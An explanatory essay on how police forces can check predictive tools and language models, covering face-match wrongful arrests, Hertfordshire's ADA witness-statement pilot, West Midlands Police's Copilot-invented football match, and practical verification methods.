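Drury and Smith's rule works best when police know the model's structure, can run diagnostics on it, hear about changes to it, and can reach someone who understands it. The table compares how well these conditions hold for predictive tools that police buy and for language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word.

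| Condition | Bought-in predictive tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the structure | Often a trade secret, though a force can ask what data the company used | Billions of numbers, with no labelled tasks or signals to inspect |
| Diagnostics police can run | Calibration checks, which need only scores and outcomes | Checks on individual statements in the text |
| Notice of version changes | Depends on the contract | Two companies may make changes: one that sells the tool and one that supplies the model inside it |
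| Someone who answers | The company's technical staff, if the contract covers their time | The seller can explain its own software, but perhaps not the model inside it |

### Predictive tools that police buy

Secrecy about how a model works makes it harder to trace a fault, more than it makes it harder to detect one. If a company had built the earlier model of couples, the in-house team could still have learned from the outcomes that its scores for elderly parents were too low. But without the model's probability tables, the team couldn't have used a parent-child monitor to find the faulty part, and only the company could have repaired it.

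An unannounced update can also distort the checks. Suppose that, among reports scored at 24%, serious violence follows 24% before the company updates the software at the start of July and 8% afterwards. If the reports are spread evenly over the year, the annual figure is 16%, so the new version appears to be wrong by 8 percentage points when it is wrong by 16. The contract should therefore require notice of every update, a version number on every output, and the right to keep the old version until the force has tested the new one. It should also set response times, as with academic developers.

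Some forces may be able to avoid commercial suppliers. The Police STAR Fund, which pays for policing research, describes a tool for preparing case files that runs inside police systems without a supplier. The researchers packaged the code so that other forces could use it. A force that runs its own copy can decide when to update it, but needs staff who can maintain it.

### Arrests after a face match

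On 14 July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Facial-recognition software had picked her out from billions of photographs taken from the internet. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges.

Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, writes that Lipps could prove she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and that police would easily have discovered this if they had investigated before the arrest. The software's manufacturer says trained officers must find independent corroboration. It isn't clear how much corroboration West Fargo police looked for. They admitted "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's AI tools, and have since changed their AI policy.

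*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) counts at least three cases reported in the past year, including this one, in which someone spent months in jail after a false match. Vagle also cites *Arrested by AI*, a January 2025 Washington Post investigation about police who ignored standards after face matches. These cases show that requiring corroboration doesn't ensure that police do it. They can't be used to estimate how often matches are wrong, because nobody has compared them with the total number of searches.

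Corroboration has to come from evidence other than the face. Suppose, for illustration, that software searches photographs of 100 million people, and one stranger in 10 million looks enough like the culprit to count as a match. The search will return about ten strangers, so even if the culprit is also in the database, each person returned has only about a 9% chance of being the culprit.

An officer who compares the photographs and agrees that the faces look alike learns very little, because the software chose all of these people for their resemblance. Phone records would be much more useful. If they would place 90% of culprits near the bank at the right time, but only 1% of strangers, a record placing a matched person there would raise the probability that this person is the culprit from 9% to 90%.

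### Why a language model is harder to check

Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Evaluation* that police could use language models to transcribe and translate interviews, write witness statements, prioritise intelligence, and summarise material for charging decisions. They expect the new national centre for AI in policing to speed up adoption.

Taka and colleagues explain that a predictive tool's probability can express confidence in its prediction, whereas a language model's probability is for the next word, given the text so far. A high probability means that the word is a likely continuation, not that the resulting statement is true. After "He is a tall man with a", the words "stocky build" are quite likely in a police statement, even if the witness never described the man's build.

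This is why police have no simple way to check their choice of language model. They can compare two plot models by checking which gave a higher probability to what the suspect did. They could run the same calculation on two language models using old witness statements, but the model with the higher score might only be better at imitating how police write.

A general language model also has no obvious limits. Software can warn the operator when a report falls outside a risk model's limits, but a general language model accepts questions about almost anything and usually gives a fluent answer, so the operator gets no such warning.

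### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

Hertfordshire Constabulary tried a language-model tool called ADA on reports of domestic abuse. An officer interviewed the victim by video, software transcribed the audio, and ADA drafted a witness statement in two or three minutes. The officer then corrected the draft, and the victim read and signed it.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, assessed the first version for the Open University. The trial was on hold at the time, so they were limited to the evidence available. They interviewed people involved in the project, including three officers who had used ADA, compared 14 AI statements with 8 that officers had written, and looked at the force's figures on working time. None of the statements came from a live prosecution.

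ADA's statements contained fewer grammatical errors (an average of 3.9, compared with 8.8), but they were harder to read and sounded less like a witness. More seriously, some included false details (hallucinations). One draft described a man as tall and stocky, with "a known history of violence", although none of this was in the interview. Another added that the weather had been clear and nothing had blocked the witness's view. Both additions could make a case look stronger than it was.

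Smaller differences may be harder to catch. In one case, according to the officer's statement, a man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand when she called 999, but according to ADA's, he took the phone and disconnected the call. Someone who hadn't heard the interview would find either version plausible, and could find out which was right only by listening to the recording or asking the victim.

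The officers who had used ADA were confident that their own review and the victim's would prevent a misleading final statement. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird were less sure, because an officer who relies on memory may not notice one extra detail, particularly when short of time. They also heard that someone was checking the statements again later, which was not part of the official process.

The supplier, Anathem, answered the Hertfordshire force's complaints and quickly fixed the early faults. New errors then appeared, which the developers traced to those fixes.

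Officers disagreed about whether ADA saved time. One officer with dyslexia reported a "huge" saving, while another found that correcting a complicated draft took longer than writing the statement. The force's figures showed an extra 54 minutes of work on incidents that led to an investigation and 14 minutes on the rest, or about 18.5 minutes on average. That estimate is rough, because it covers few incidents and officers were still helping to develop the tool.

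A randomised trial in the United States gives better evidence on speed. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird cite Adams and colleagues, who found in 2024 that Draft One, a tool that turns body-camera audio into reports, didn't help officers write them faster. Police may also not know whom to call about an error in Draft One, since Axon sells it but based it on OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Both studies are old by the standards of this technology. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird concluded that ADA's first version hadn't proved its worth, but a rewritten version was ready for testing by March 2025 and may be much better.

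### The football match that never happened

In West Midlands Police, false AI output got past several layers of people who could have checked it. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, the safety advisory group, which advises the city council on events, decided that no Maccabi supporters should attend, as the police had recommended.

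For the group's meeting on 24 October, the police wrote a report that mentioned a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter he wrote as chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026) reports that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, a general AI assistant.

The false match can't have caused the original ban, because the report came eight days later. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) traces other AI material to a police letter of 10 October, before the decision. The letter made questionable claims about disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. Cooke found that officers didn't repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but he thinks their commanders had those inaccuracies in mind when recommending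 the ban.

AI output may therefore have contributed to the ban, but nobody has shown that the decision depended on it. The police also had intelligence about planned protests and about calls for local people to arm themselves.

Several of the report's errors may have had nothing to do with AI. For example, it said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, but Dutch police told inspectors the number was 1,200. The chief constable later described the 5,000 as a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment of the Maccabi supporters. The Dutch survey of police officers suggests that false output is especially likely to go unchallenged when it agrees with what officers already believe.

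Whoever ran the search should have looked up the match, which would have taken a minute or two. The force's intelligence unit should have validated the material, but Cooke found that some of it had bypassed the unit. Cooke also found that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The officer who wrote the report and the senior officers who oversaw it also had chances to check it. The Home Affairs Committee also criticised the advisory group for not challenging the police evidence.

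The chief constable told MPs in December and again in January that AI hadn't produced the false match, then corrected this by letter on 12 January 2026. The committee found that people in the force knew about Copilot's role before his second appearance but hadn't told him. It also criticised him for not asking more questions.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, said in August 2026 that it was investigating five people, including the former chief constable. One is a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC hasn't yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. It describes the 24 October report as underpinning the ban, but at most the report underpinned the group's later reconsideration.

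The acting chief constable paused the use of Copilot across the force, according to The JC's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*. But the Home Affairs Committee had seen evidence that staff were already using it without authorisation, so a ban alone may not prevent a repeat. The force's ethics committee couldn't have helped unless someone had told it that staff were using the tool.

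*Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (Police Professional, 2026) lists the recommendations in the inspectorate's final report. They include strong quality checks on any intelligence or risk assessment that police prepare with AI. The report also recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare when they have used AI and always have a person verify the output.

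### Checks that police can still run

A police force can test a language model on cases where officers already know the answer. For a statement-writing tool, experienced officers could take 200 recorded interviews, list the important facts in each, and count how many the draft changes or omits, and how many it invents. They should test the transcript separately from the draft. If the transcription gets 95% of the facts right and the drafting preserves 95% of those, only about 90% will be correct in the draft.

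Even if none of the 200 drafts contains a serious invention, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or 75 in every 5,000 statements. Police therefore also have to check each statement they use.

The most useful check on a single statement is to trace it to a source. A drafting tool could link each sentence to the moment in the recording that supports it, so the officer wouldn't have to rely on memory. If an assistant searches the web, the officer should open the original page, because the assistant's summary of it may also be wrong. This catches invented statements but not omissions, so the officer also has to start from the recording and look for what the draft left out.

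Repeated runs can help too, because a language model often produces different text from the same request. Suppose a model invents a detail in 20% of runs, independently each time. If the detail appears once, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of four more runs will leave it out. But if the model invents the detail in 95% of runs, that chance is only 19%. Disagreement between runs is a good reason to investigate, but a statement that appears in every run may still be false.

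After each update, the force should rerun the whole set of known cases. Hertfordshire's experience shows why testing only the repaired fault isn't enough. If the supplier doesn't announce updates, the force could run 20 of the cases every week and compare the facts in the results rather than the wording, which will vary.

These checks suggest a modified rule for language models. When one statement fails a check, the officer should discard it and go back to the source. For the West Ham match, a list of fixtures would have been enough, and calling Microsoft would have added nothing. When the same kind of error keeps appearing, the force should suspend that use of the tool and call the supplier, because officers can't correct the cause themselves.

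### Does AI weaken officers' judgement?

Laperruque warns of "synthetic suspicion", in which AI supplies the reason for a stop, search or arrest. One of his examples is a Palantir tool for US immigration officers, which maps possible targets for deportation and scores how likely they are to be at an address. An officer testified that a raid was based on one of the tool's leads, and that he didn't know what data the recommendation used. Without knowing that, he couldn't have judged whether the tool fitted the case.

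Vagle makes a related argument about "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt a machine's answer instead of reasoning for themselves. The Lipps case fits this description, but a single case can't show whether the software weakened officers' judgement or whether they would have investigated just as poorly after a bad tip from a person.

British investigators are looking into similar concerns. In June, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) reported an investigation into a Derbyshire officer. In October, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported that the IOPC was investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for allegedly using Copilot in criminal cases. It isn't clear whether both reports concern the same officer, and neither allegation is proven.

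Officers also make mistakes without AI. Some of the Hertfordshire officers said that typing notes had made them miss what victims were telling them. With ADA running, they could look at the victim and think about the next question, and one used the time to check earlier incidents and ask about them. If this happens often, a tool that produces flawed drafts could still lead to better interviews. But the evidence is a few officers' impressions, and a plain recording might have freed their attention just as well.

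The evidence on time savings is also weak. The College of Policing says that most forces' own evaluations of AI investigation tools suggest productivity gains, but it wants more robust studies. The researchers behind the case-file tool think it could halve preparation time, but have yet to confirm this in operational use. May and Milne argue in *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?* that AI is entering investigations without acceptable scientific standards. That criticism seems fair for the tools described here, though it is a reason to test them rather than reject them all.

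The case for AI is stronger for drafting interview records than for identifying suspects. An officer can check a draft against the recording, and the witness can correct it. A face match or an address score gives the officer a reason to act before there is any other evidence, so a mistake can send police to an innocent person's door.

Even a good drafting tool gives officers an incentive to skip checking its drafts. Suppose it saves 20 minutes of writing and a proper check takes 15. An officer who checks every draft saves 5 minutes, while one who signs without reading saves 20. If a force measures only the time per statement, its most careful officers will look slow.
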